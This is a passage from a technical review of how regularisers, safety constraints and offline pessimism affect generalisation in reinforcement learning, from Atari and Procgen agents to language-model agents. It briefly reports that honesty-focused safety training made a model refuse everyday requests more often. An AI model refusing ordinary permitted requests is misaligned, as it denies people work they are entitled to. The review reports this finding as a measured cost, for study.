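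A simpler approach is to put the altered pictures straight into PPO's objective, but this distorts the ratio PPO uses to weight each recorded action. The ratio is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Before any update the two policies are identical, so the ratio should be 1. But if the policy gives the action a probability of 0.8 on the original picture and 0.5 on its greyscale copy, using the copy only for the new probability makes the ratio 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

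A consistency penalty randomly samples changes of one kind, which can be very large, whereas a local-invariance penalty covers every tiny change to the picture. Turning a pure red pixel grey changes its red value by about 180 levels out of 255, while most of the Atari penalties allow a change of 1. Raileanu and colleagues also use a "crop" that shifts the whole picture by up to 12 pixels. In Korkmaz's tests, shifts of one or two pixels ruined both standard and robust Atari agents. The consistency penalty does not protect against an adversary, though, because random sampling can miss the most harmful change.

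The researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, with ten runs per game. This table gives average scores as a percentage of PPO's:

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| Altered pictures in PPO's objective, best transformation per game | 109 | 131 |
| DrAC, best transformation per game | 120 | 138 |
| DrAC, transformation chosen during training | 119 | 140 |
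| DrAC, crop in every game | 113 | 133 |
| DrAC, transformation picked at random for each update | 100 | 103 |
| Rand-FM, which randomises a layer applied to the picture | 88 | 78 |

A few games raise the average gain to 40%, while the median game gained 18.5%. Nearly all the benefit disappears when the transformation is chosen at random, even though the penalty and the eight transformations are the same as in the best automatic method. Constant switching may itself do some harm, but the result suggests that a consistency penalty helps only when its transformation suits the game. Crop was the best choice in eight games, and changing the colours was best in Ninja, Climber and Miner.

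Raileanu and colleagues also checked whether the agents had learned to ignore irrelevant scenery. They replaced a level's background and measured how much the action probabilities changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average change was 0.25 for PPO and 0.16 for DrAC with automatic choice.

### A racetrack in every colour

In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) apply a similar penalty to the network's internal features. Their agent learns to drive on a track with one background colour. The penalty is the squared difference between the outputs of the network's last hidden layer for the original picture and for a recoloured copy. They compared it with several alternatives on the game CarRacing, using five training runs each:

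| Training | Return, original colour | Average return, all colours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 554 | 60 |
| Domain randomisation of the colour | −17 | −35 |
| Dropout | 696 | 154 |
| Weight penalty | 692 | 61 |
| Feature penalty, weight 10 | 622 | 324 |
| Feature penalty, weight 50 | 640 | 553 |

The stronger penalty raised the average return across all colours ninefold without lowering the return on the original colour. Domain randomisation failed even though it used the same range of colours, apparently because the agent had to learn to drive while the picture kept changing. With the feature penalty, the agent learned to drive on one background and learned separately that the background did not matter. The weight penalty improved driving on the original track but did not improve it on other colours, so better training scores alone do not explain the gain.

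This test suits the method because the test colours come from the range that the penalty covers. It does not measure how the agent performs on a track with a different shape. Slaoui and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much an agent's return can differ between two colour schemes. The bound shrinks as the agent's action probabilities become less sensitive to colour but, as with the generalisation gap, the difference can be small even when the agent scores badly under both schemes.

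### When the agent needs what it ignores

Mirroring a picture often changes which action is best. Raileanu and colleagues point out that flipping the picture swaps the rewards for moving left and right. An invented game illustrates how this can lower scores. A coin worth 10 lies behind one of two doors, with a lamp above the correct one, and is on the left in half the levels. An ordinary agent can always earn 10 by opening the door under the lamp.

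Now add a consistency penalty for mirrored pictures. The mirror image of a level with the lamp on the left is a level with the lamp on the right, so an agent that fully satisfies the penalty must open the left door with the same probability p in both. Its average return is

½ × 10p + ½ × 10(1 − p) = 5

whatever p is. The penalty has removed the only useful information in the picture, and the agent does no better than guessing. A greyscale penalty would cost nothing here, because the lamp's position is enough.

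If both doors have equally bright lamps, blue for the coin and red for the empty room, a greyscale penalty has the same effect as the mirror. Both kinds of level turn into the same grey picture, so the agent must act alike in both and again earns 5. With a small penalty weight, the agent could act somewhat inconsistently and keep the reward. For the mirror, a better solution is to swap "left" and "right" in the policy along with the picture. The mirrored copies then correctly teach the agent that a mirrored level calls for the mirrored action.

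Whether a feature matters also depends on the reward. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a maze with a red zone. The agent needs to know where the zone is if entering it loses it 1 point, but can ignore the zone if there is no penalty. An agent trained to ignore the zone would start at a disadvantage if its next task penalised entering it, so a regulariser can improve scores on new levels and still slow transfer to a new task.

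On Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, using greyscale or randomly filtered images in PPO's objective lowered scores on unseen levels well below those of ordinary PPO. DrAC used the same transformations and matched or beat PPO. Distortion of PPO's probability ratio is therefore a better explanation for those failures than missing colour information.

### Adversaries that change the style or the features

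Choosing a transformation by hand requires knowing what the agent can safely ignore. Two adversarial methods try to learn this during training. *Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman and Xue, 2023) presents ARPO, which first sorts recorded images into three groups by appearance. A generator then repaints an image from one group in the style of another. Training rewards the generator for changing the agent's action probabilities and penalises the agent when they change. The generator must also be able to recover the original from the repainted image, which discourages it from erasing objects.

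The dual-agent framework trains two agents without an image generator. Each agent has an *encoder*, which turns the picture into a list of features, and a policy network, which turns the features into action probabilities. The two encoders produce different features for the same picture. Each agent's loss falls when its own policy gives similar probabilities for both sets of features, and when the other agent's policy gives different probabilities for them. Each agent therefore learns to act consistently under changes that the other is trained to make as disruptive as possible.

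The table shows scores on unseen levels of the eight Procgen games that both papers used. ARPO's agents trained on 200 easy levels, and the dual-agent framework's on 500 hard ones, so each method should be compared only with the PPO column beside it:

| Game | PPO, easy | ARPO | PPO, hard | Dual-agent, first agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 2.24 | 2.92 | 0.49 | 7.90 |
| BossFight | 6.40 | 2.88 | 6.20 | 7.96 |
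| CaveFlyer | 4.77 | 5.46 | 3.16 | 2.77 |
| Chaser | 2.85 | 2.18 | 2.63 | 4.22 |
| Climber | 4.37 | 4.73 | 3.23 | 4.47 |
| CoinRun | 8.53 | 7.01 | 4.59 | 6.71 |
| Dodgeball | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.59 | 1.55 |
| FruitBot | 24.40 | 24.51 | 1.04 | 8.03 |

ARPO beat PPO in seven of the 16 games and lost in nine, though Rahman and Xue emphasise that it does better in many games. Its largest loss was 55% in BossFight, and it lost about 18% in both StarPilot and CoinRun. With only three training runs per game, the small differences mean little.

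ARPO's generator repaints important objects as well as backgrounds, which could explain some of the losses. In BossFight, the player must spot and dodge small projectiles, and an agent trained to act the same way however they look may find them harder to recognise. ARPO also scored 40% below PPO on BossFight's training levels, so the agent had trouble even learning the game. Running ARPO with a generator that could alter only the background would test whether repainting objects causes the losses.

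The dual-agent framework did much better, raising the average score from 2.87 to 5.45. BigFish and FruitBot account for 70% of that gain. The scores are averaged over all of training, so an agent that learns quickly scores well even if a slower one eventually catches up. The loss from each agent's data updates both encoders, which may give them more experience to learn from than PPO alone had.

The framework lost 12% in CaveFlyer, where ARPO gained 14%, but gained 28% in BossFight, where ARPO did worst. This suggests that neither game was unsuitable for adversarial training in general. The results may differ because the two adversaries changed different things, though the levels and the length of training also differed.

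### Gains that ignoring details does not explain

The condition about ignoring irrelevant variation fits the colour results well. It also fits RADIAL's failure to raise scores on unseen Procgen levels, whose layout and scenery differ by more than tiny changes to each pixel.

DrAC also scored 19% higher on the levels it trained on. Ignoring the background does not explain this gain, because it should help most on new backgrounds. Part of DrAC's gain on unseen levels therefore probably comes from learning the game better, perhaps because the altered images provide more varied examples.

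It is harder still to design a regulariser for changed physics, because an agent on a slippery floor may need to respond to the change. In *Regularized Parameter Uncertainty for Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moure, Cheng and colleagues nevertheless improved scores under new physics with a regulariser that doesn't refer to any particular feature of the environment. Each weight in their policy network is a random number with a learned mean and spread, redrawn at every step. The regulariser penalises a weight when its mean is more than 10 times its spread. A weight with a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.05 has a ratio of 12, so its penalty is (12 − 10)² = 4. Widening the spread to 0.06 lowers the ratio to 10 and removes the penalty. The agent therefore has to find behaviour that still works when its network varies slightly.

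The agents trained with one set of physical settings and were then tested on many combinations of new lengths, masses, forces and friction. Their average score was higher than a standard network's on all four tasks, rising from 530 to 670 on swinging up a pole on a cart, from 161 to 422 on Acrobot, from 671 to 750 on a four-legged robot and from 213 to 311 on a two-legged one. The researchers also tried five kinds of agent on a real cart and pole, and report that only theirs transferred. A policy that tolerates noise in its own commands may also tolerate a body that responds differently to them, much as RARL's agents learned to handle new masses by resisting pushes.

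The older regularisers gave mixed results in the same tests. An entropy bonus raised the two-legged robot's score by 41% but lowered the four-legged robot's by 19%. Dropout raised the four-legged robot's score by 6% and lowered the two-legged robot's by 15%. The tests varied leg length, joint damping and friction for both robots, so the kind of change at test time cannot explain which regulariser helped. Moure and colleagues suggest that the two-legged task is less stable, and found that it was the most sensitive to how much noise their own method allowed in the weights.

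## Safety constraints and pessimism about unfamiliar actions

Two further training objectives are designed to restrict what an agent does. Constrained training maximises the return while keeping expected harm below a limit. Pessimistic offline training, for agents that learn only from recorded data, lowers the estimated value of actions the data rarely contain. If an agent trained in either way scores badly in a new environment, it may lack the ability it needs there or have it but not use it.

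The experiments so far don't show that safety constraints or pessimism generally harm generalisation. Constrained agents often exceed their limits when the physics changes, though adding noise to their actions during training sometimes prevents this. Pessimistic agents do badly on new game levels, but they mostly do badly on their training levels too.

### A limit on expected harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost to the usual reward, such as 1 for each collision. If V(π) is a policy's expected return, C(π) its expected total cost and d the limit, the aim is to

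maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Many algorithms turn this into a single objective, the *Lagrangian*:

V(π) − λ[C(π) − d]

Here λ is the weight of the penalty for harm. Training adjusts the policy to increase this total. It also raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, while the cost is under the limit.

In this invented example, a delivery robot has a cost limit of 2 per trip:

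| Behaviour | Return | Cost on a dry floor | Cost on a wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Drive slowly | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a dry floor, the best policy drives fast on a third of trips and slowly on the rest. Its average cost is exactly 2 and its average return is 7.33. On a wet floor, the same policy has an average cost of 5. Training has ended, so λ no longer rises to correct this.

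A robot trained on the wet floor would drive slowly on two thirds of trips and stay put on the others, for a return of 4. If it then worked on a dry floor, its cost would fall to 0.67, but its return would still be 4 instead of 7.33. With a limit of 0, it would never move. Staying put meets any limit on either floor, so a low cost in a new environment is hard to interpret without the return.

*SPiDR* (2025) describes the problem for robots trained in simulation, where the policy must meet its safety limit under real physics with no earlier experience of the real environment. Training against worst-case dynamics is one approach, but it can make the robot as cautious as the one trained on the wet floor. Constraints learned from examples can also be too strict. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that VICRL, which learns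 constraints this way, restricted agents so much that they failed complex manipulation tasks.

The limits can also change. Some agents receive their limits as an input, so a user can adjust them without retraining. *CORMA* (2026) tested one such method, CDT, with several limits at once and found that CDT severely violated them when their combination differed from the combinations in the training data. Costs can change too, for example when obstacles move. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl and Mattick, 2026) proposes storing costs separately from the physics and rewards, so that retraining has to update only one matrix of weights.

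*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) gave agents a model that predicts how many steps away danger is, froze the model after the first task, and trained the policy further on a second. On the second task, under several cost limits, these agents learned faster than agents that transferred only a policy, and still met the limits. This is evidence that knowledge of danger can transfer, but the experiment did not measure how safe the agents were on the second task before retraining.

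### Safe transfer with noisy actions

In *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2024) train a *guide* agent to avoid hazards, then use it to protect a second agent, the *student*, as it learns a task under different physics. The guide has no task of its own and would probably learn to do nothing if it only had to meet a cost limit, so they reward it for the distance it moves.

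They disturbed the guide's actions during training with random noise or an adversary that tried to increase the cost. A third group of guides received an entropy bonus instead. The guides steered a small simulated robot around three courses, which Zubia and colleagues then repeated with 64 combinations of mass and friction, each between half and one and a half times the normal value. The table shows the costs for random noise, where a strength of 0.29 means that noise made up 29% of each command:

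| Noise strength | One hazard: average, worst | Five hazards: average, worst | Eight hazards and eight vases: average, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 317, 805 | 269, 863 | 89, 537 |
| 0.12 | 438, 874 | 179, 843 | 34, 90 |
| 0.23 | 0.2, 2.3 | 22, 91 | 127, 286 |
| 0.29 | 0.1, 3.2 | 18, 96 | 168, 859 |
| 0.35 | 12, 135 | 59, 272 | 190, 834 |
| Cost limit in training | 5 | 8 | 25 |

On the first course, two guides stayed within the limit under all 64 combinations. On the second, noise lowered the cost at every strength tested, but even the best guide's average cost was more than twice the limit. On the third, only noise of strength 0.12 lowered the average cost, and stronger noise raised it.

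Much of the difference may be due to chance. Zubia and colleagues trained only one batch of guides and warn against drawing conclusions about the best noise strength. The guide listed with an entropy bonus weight of 0.0 and the guide without noise seem to have had almost the same training, yet their worst costs on the first course were 147 and 805, respectively.

Most guides earned similar rewards for distance in normal physics, so the noise did not make them safe by making them stand still. For changed physics, the paper reports the guides' costs but not their rewards, so a guide that looks safer there may only have moved less.

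The student takes its own actions until it incurs a cost, and then the guide takes over. While the student's costs are too high, it also earns a bonus for imitating the guide. Zubia and colleagues tested this on the five-hazard course with a heavy robot and a slippery floor. The student was safe almost from the start and soon earned close to its highest return when its guide had been trained at a noise strength of 0.29, but it took longer to learn a similar strategy when its guide had been trained without noise. Robustness training therefore improved safety and early returns in this test, though the test compared only one pair of guides in one physical setting.

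A guide that is safe itself can still fail to help a student learn safely. On the one-hazard course, the guide trained at 0.29 had a worst cost of only 3.2. But under the least favourable physics, a student that used it had almost three times the initial cost of a student without a guide. A student with a different learning algorithm had at least 63% lower initial costs with the same guide, so the guide was not the only cause. Zubia and colleagues point out that doing nothing is often safe everywhere but teaches a student nothing, and that a guide that takes some risks may lead to less harm overall.

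### The conservative penalty

An offline agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and cannot try an action to check its value. If its network overestimates the value of a rarely recorded action, no new experience corrects the error.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, counter this with a method called CQL, which adds a penalty to the loss:

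loss = ½(Q − target)² + α × [average Q under μ − average Q under β]

Here β is the share of each action in the recorded data, and μ favours actions that the network currently values highly. The penalty lowers the values of actions that are more common under μ than in the data, and raises the others. In a common version, the first average becomes ln Σ exp Q(s, a), which is close to the highest value when that value is far above the rest.

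For a single state, the loss is lowest when

Q(a) = target − α[μ(a)/β(a) − 1]

Suppose a delivery robot took route A on 90% of recorded trips and route B on 10%. For simplicity, μ gives each route a weight of one half.

| Estimate | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 12 |
| α = 0.25 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| α = 1 | 10.4 | 8.0 |

The agent switches from B to A once α exceeds 0.45. If a few lucky trips inflated the estimate for B and its true value is 8, the stronger penalty prevents a mistake. If B's true value is 12, the agent earns 2 points less per trip because of the penalty.

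Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value in recorded states is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high, as it is for route A here. An earlier form of the penalty has only the first average and lowers every value. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this earlier form as too conservative.

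CQL distorts action values on purpose, whereas Korkmaz regards the distortion in robustly trained agents as an unintended harm.

### Imitation and offline learning on new levels

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared offline methods with *behavioural cloning*, which simply trains a network to imitate the recorded actions. They recorded a million steps from a trained PPO agent on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, then tested the new agents on unseen levels. These are average scores over five training runs in six of the games:

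| Game | Imitation, training levels | CQL, training levels | Imitation, unseen levels | CQL, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BossFight | 7.16 | 8.57 | 5.87 | 8.13 |
| StarPilot | 20.91 | 26.36 | 17.69 | 22.42 |
| FruitBot | 27.35 | 19.42 | 21.18 | 16.99 |
| Maze | 9.00 | 7.34 | 4.46 | 3.04 |
| Climber | 8.27 | 1.89 | 4.91 | 0.98 |
| Miner | 12.36 | 6.98 | 7.85 | 2.21 |

Imitation beat CQL on unseen levels in 14 of the 16 games, all except BossFight and StarPilot. When half the data came from a weaker player, it still beat CQL in 12. The PPO agent, which had learned by playing, did better on average than any agent trained on recordings.

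Mediratta and colleagues suggest that offline methods fall behind because they are risk-averse, so in an unfamiliar state they avoid actions not seen in training and fall back on poor ones. But with the expert data, the method that did best on the training levels also did best on the unseen levels in all 16 games. In Climber, CQL scored 1.89 on its training levels, so most of its disadvantage did not come from meeting new levels.

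Limited variety in the data is a better explanation for the drop between training and unseen levels. Increasing the number of levels from 200 to as many as 100,000, while keeping the data at a million steps, raised scores on unseen levels for every method. This included imitation learning, which has no penalty for unfamiliar actions. Recording ten times as many steps on the same 200 levels helped only slightly. The PPO agents that supplied the data also trained on more levels, so part of the gain may come from better examples to copy.

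Variety does not explain why CQL does worse than imitation on the same data. In a separate test where agents were trained and tested on a single level, offline methods matched or beat imitation in most games when the data included weaker play. This agrees with *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022), which found that offline learning has an advantage when data are noisy or rewards are rare. Learning many levels at once may simply be harder for CQL. But the single-level test also had far more data per level, which would make a penalty on rare actions less harmful, so pessimism could still explain part of the gap.

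Running CQL on the same data with several penalty weights would help separate these explanations. Mediratta and colleagues tried weights of 0.5, 1, 4 and 8 and chose 4 for its combined score on training levels and separate validation levels. They do not report the scores for the other weights, but a weaker penalty evidently did not do better on this measure. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions* (2021) also suggests that the penalty is not the main obstacle. It kept CQL but changed how the network learns to represent images, and the resulting agent outperformed other offline methods on Procgen.

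Mediratta and colleagues also trained agents on human demonstrations from WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent has to buy a product that fits a written description. They show the results only as a chart. Imitation had a higher average score than CQL and BCQ. However, BCQ, which considers only actions similar to those in the data, had the highest rate of perfect purchases on the training instructions. Mediratta and colleagues think BCQ buys only when it is confident, while the imitating agent also buys less certain matches and earns partial credit. On new instructions, imitation led on both measures.

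### Where the pessimism falls

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, varied the amount of pessimism directly. Their task is to move a two-jointed arm's hand to the centre of a circle, with its shoulder fixed somewhere on the edge. They trained networks with the shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested them in others. The networks learned to copy action values that the researchers had lowered by a chosen amount. A return of 1 is about the best possible:

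| Largest reduction in any value | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern at each position: unseen positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Different patterns: training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Different patterns: unseen positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Even extreme pessimism did no harm when the reductions followed the same pattern at each position. When the patterns differed between positions, generalisation worsened as pessimism increased, although at the highest level the networks also failed in training. The patterns can easily differ in recorded data, for example if the demonstrator tried an action in one position but not in another.

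Weltevrede and colleagues then trained ordinary offline agents on data from a single shoulder position. With IQL, another cautious offline method, agents scored 0.49 in unseen positions after training on expert data and 0.32 after training on poor data. Adding a consistency penalty for 90-degree rotations, similar to the one in DrAC, raised these scores to 0.98 and 0.85. The researchers applied the penalty only to the network that chooses actions, so the agents improved without any change to how the other network learned its pessimistic values. The penalty worked because the researchers already knew that rotation did not matter in this task. They measured only returns, so the experiment does not show whether better generalisation would come with more harm.

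### Lost and unused abilities

An agent's ability is *lost* if training has removed what its network needs to perform a task. It is *unused* if the network still has what it needs but a limit or penalty keeps the agent from acting on it. Both cases can produce the same score. Suppose two robots each score 20 in a new building under a strict safety limit. When their operator relaxes the limit without retraining them, one scores 80 and the other 25. The first robot had an ability it wasn't using, while the second lacks that ability. Only a comparison with a robot trained without the limit could suggest whether the limit caused this.

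Agents that receive their limits as an input, such as those in *CORMA*, suit this test well. An experimenter could relax the limits in an unseen environment and record both return and harm. With BCQ, the experimenter could instead relax the rule that excludes unusual actions. If the shopping agent then bought more of the right products, it could probably already recognise them before the change. Mediratta and colleagues do not report such a test.

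A local-invariance penalty has no setting that can be relaxed after training. Korkmaz's forced-action test comes closer to such a change, and its results suggest that her robust agents' ranking of actions was wrong, not just unused. But the test used only familiar games, so it cannot show whether the agents lost an ability they would need elsewhere.

Another option is to remove the penalty and retrain the agent briefly. If it recovers much faster than a new agent learns, it probably kept something useful, but this could be general visual features rather than the missing skill. The experiment by Weltevrede and colleagues is similarly ambiguous, since the consistency penalty also taught the agents something new about rotation. Zubia and colleagues' guides cannot settle the question either, because they never learned the student's task and so had no skill at it to lose. The difference between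 losing a skill and not using it also matters for language models trained to refuse harmful requests, since a model that refuses may still be able to comply.

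## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language-model agent reads a description of its situation and writes its next action as text, such as a search query or "open the fridge". Unlike an Atari agent, it starts reinforcement learning with many abilities, because its developers first train it to predict large amounts of text. The main risk is therefore that reinforcement learning removes these abilities.

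In two 2026 studies, training in one environment changed average scores in other environments by only a few points, raising them in one study and lowering them in the other. OpenAI found that training a model for honest and careful conduct did not lower its scores on four tests of ability, but the model refused everyday requests more often.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

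The usual regulariser compares the model with a fixed copy saved before training, called the reference model. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives response y to a prompt, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the same response, and β is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as their probabilities diverge.

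The best possible policy for this objective has a known form, which *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses in a proof:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

R(y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one response earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. The probability of the rewarded response after training depends on β and on how likely it was at the start:

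| Probability before training | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.005% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

A strong penalty therefore slows specialisation most when the task requires responses the model almost never produces. Such responses are hard to learn even without a penalty, because the model has to produce a response before it can be rewarded for it.

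The formula also keeps equally rewarded responses in their original proportions. If three unrewarded responses start with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 10% and β is 0.25, they end at 9.4%, 3.1% and 1.6%, still in the ratio 6:2:1. Korkmaz found nearly the opposite with local-invariance penalties, which scrambled the order of the actions that Atari agents did not choose. Those penalties compare an agent's outputs on two slightly different inputs, whereas the KL penalty compares two models on the same input, so it doesn't discourage a model from reacting to small differences in a prompt.

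Developers usually apply the KL penalty only to training prompts, so it protects behaviour on other tasks indirectly at best.

### Weakening or removing the penalty

*Where to Look* (2026) trained agents to explore a scene until they reached a target viewpoint. Reinforcement learning lowered their success rate from 24.8% to 15.0% with the penalty coefficient β at 0.05, and to 9.4% with a weaker penalty of 0.01. The agents also became worse at judging when to stop.

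*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) studied how models memorise false answers that they produce during training. The penalty, with β at 0.001, lowered the memorisation score by an average of only 0.52 points. A larger β might have lowered it further.

Reinforcement learning can also preserve old abilities without an explicit penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, then tested it on unrelated tasks. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached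 similar scores on the new tasks but caused much more forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. They argue that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the starting model because it trains on responses the model itself produces. In the image experiment, supervised training on correct labels constructed to be as close as possible to the starting model's outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that distance from the starting model matters more than the training method.

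*GFT* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning largely preserved general reasoning while supervised fine-tuning damaged it. But *CapTrack* (2026) measured an average loss of about 4% across groups of abilities after reinforcement learning on legal questions. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), every training run eventually collapsed to a score of zero because the model lost the instruction-following ability that the method depended on. That method learns partly from data that the current model did not produce, a kind of reinforcement learning that Shenfeld and colleagues did not test.

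A more selective penalty may preserve abilities with less effect on new learning. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises changes in how the model distributes probability among correct answers. Removing that part of the penalty caused pronounced forgetting in mathematics. Estimating the penalty from more examples at a time improved retention with little effect on learning the new task.

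### Training in one environment and testing in four others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured zero-shot generalisation without any safety training. They used Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The five text environments were WebShop, the shopping site from the offline experiments; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts items for a game; ALFWorld, which sets household tasks; and BabyAI, a grid world.

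Training used GRPO, a common algorithm that has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each success a weight of 1.73 and each failure a weight of −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

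Xi and colleagues trained a separate agent in each environment and tested it in all five. The 7B model's average scores over eight attempts per task were:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
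| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The 7B model gained an average of 3.44 points on unseen environments and the 3B model 3.32, compared with 41 and 51 points in the environments they trained in. Across both models, scores rose for 28 of the 40 pairs of training and unseen environments and fell for 12. BabyAI accounts for about 60% of the 7B model's total gain on unseen environments, while the average change was close to zero on SearchQA and slightly negative on ALFWorld. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which environments the researchers chose.

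Training in BabyAI caused the largest loss, cutting the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the agent learning to depend on the lists of available actions that BabyAI provides. The robotic zookeeper came to rely on its maps in the same way.

Agents generalised much better to harder tasks in a familiar environment. Training the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

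Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then another, in all 20 possible orders. The second round of training lowered the score in the first environment by only 2 points on average. They conclude that these agents match or exceed agents trained only in the second environment, but their final scores show this in just 5 of the 20 cases, and the agents trained in both scored 2.3 points lower on average. Some losses were much larger. After training in ALFWorld and then WebShop, the agent's score in BabyAI, where it had never trained, fell from the starting model's 67.0 to 49.7.

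### Which training environments preserve other abilities

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran a similar experiment at Meta and found mostly losses. They used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and replaced three of the environments with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. The model at first almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they gave it supervised practice there, as well as in WebShop and ALFWorld. They then trained it with GRPO in one environment at a time and repeated each run three times. The success rates, in per cent, were:

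| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after supervised practice) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All 12 scores in other environments fell, by an average of 4.4 points. The supervised practice may explain part of the difference from the Qwen results, since it gave the model recently learned skills that it could lose. It cannot explain all of the difference, because scores also fell in Sokoban, where the model had no such practice. Neither study varied the KL penalty, so neither shows how much the penalty affected these changes.

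Training in SciWorld did the least damage, and training in ALFWorld did the most. Liu and colleagues propose that agents keep more of their ability when the training environment gives them more information to process and requires longer plans. They measured the average description length and the average number of steps per attempt. SciWorld and Sokoban had long descriptions and long attempts, whereas WebShop's attempts were shorter and ALFWorld's descriptions were about half as long. But with only four environments, many other differences could explain the ranking.

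SciWorld agents also learned the least in their own environment, which could explain why they forgot less. When Liu and colleagues trained these agents for longer, the agents' average loss elsewhere rose from 2.2 points to 4.0. However, Sokoban agents trained for longer gained more in their own environment than ALFWorld agents did (68 points compared with 61) and lost less elsewhere (4.7 points compared with 6.7). Forgetting therefore seems to depend on both the amount of training and the environment.

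Liu and colleagues ran a better test by changing the environments themselves, adding irrelevant text to the descriptions in half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, a description might mention a monitor showing a shopping page. Across two starting models, 11 of the 15 scores in other environments rose, three fell and one stayed the same. For the agent trained in WebShop after supervised practice, the ALFWorld score rose from 17.0 to 25.8, above the starting model's score, while its WebShop score fell by only one point.

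They take this as evidence that rich information preserves general ability. But the added text was deliberately useless, so the agents may instead have learned to ignore distractions, much as Procgen agents learned to ignore scenery through data augmentation.

Written reasoning also made a large difference. Without step-by-step reasoning, the agent trained in Sokoban after supervised practice scored 74.8% on Sokoban, compared with 49.8% with it. But it scored lower without reasoning on ALFWorld (9.2% compared with 20.0%) and WebShop (25.8% compared with 34.0%).

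### The cost of training for safe conduct

Safety training rewards a model for behaviour such as being honest or declining to help with something dangerous. It could weaken the model's other abilities, or make the model refuse harmless requests that it is still able to handle.

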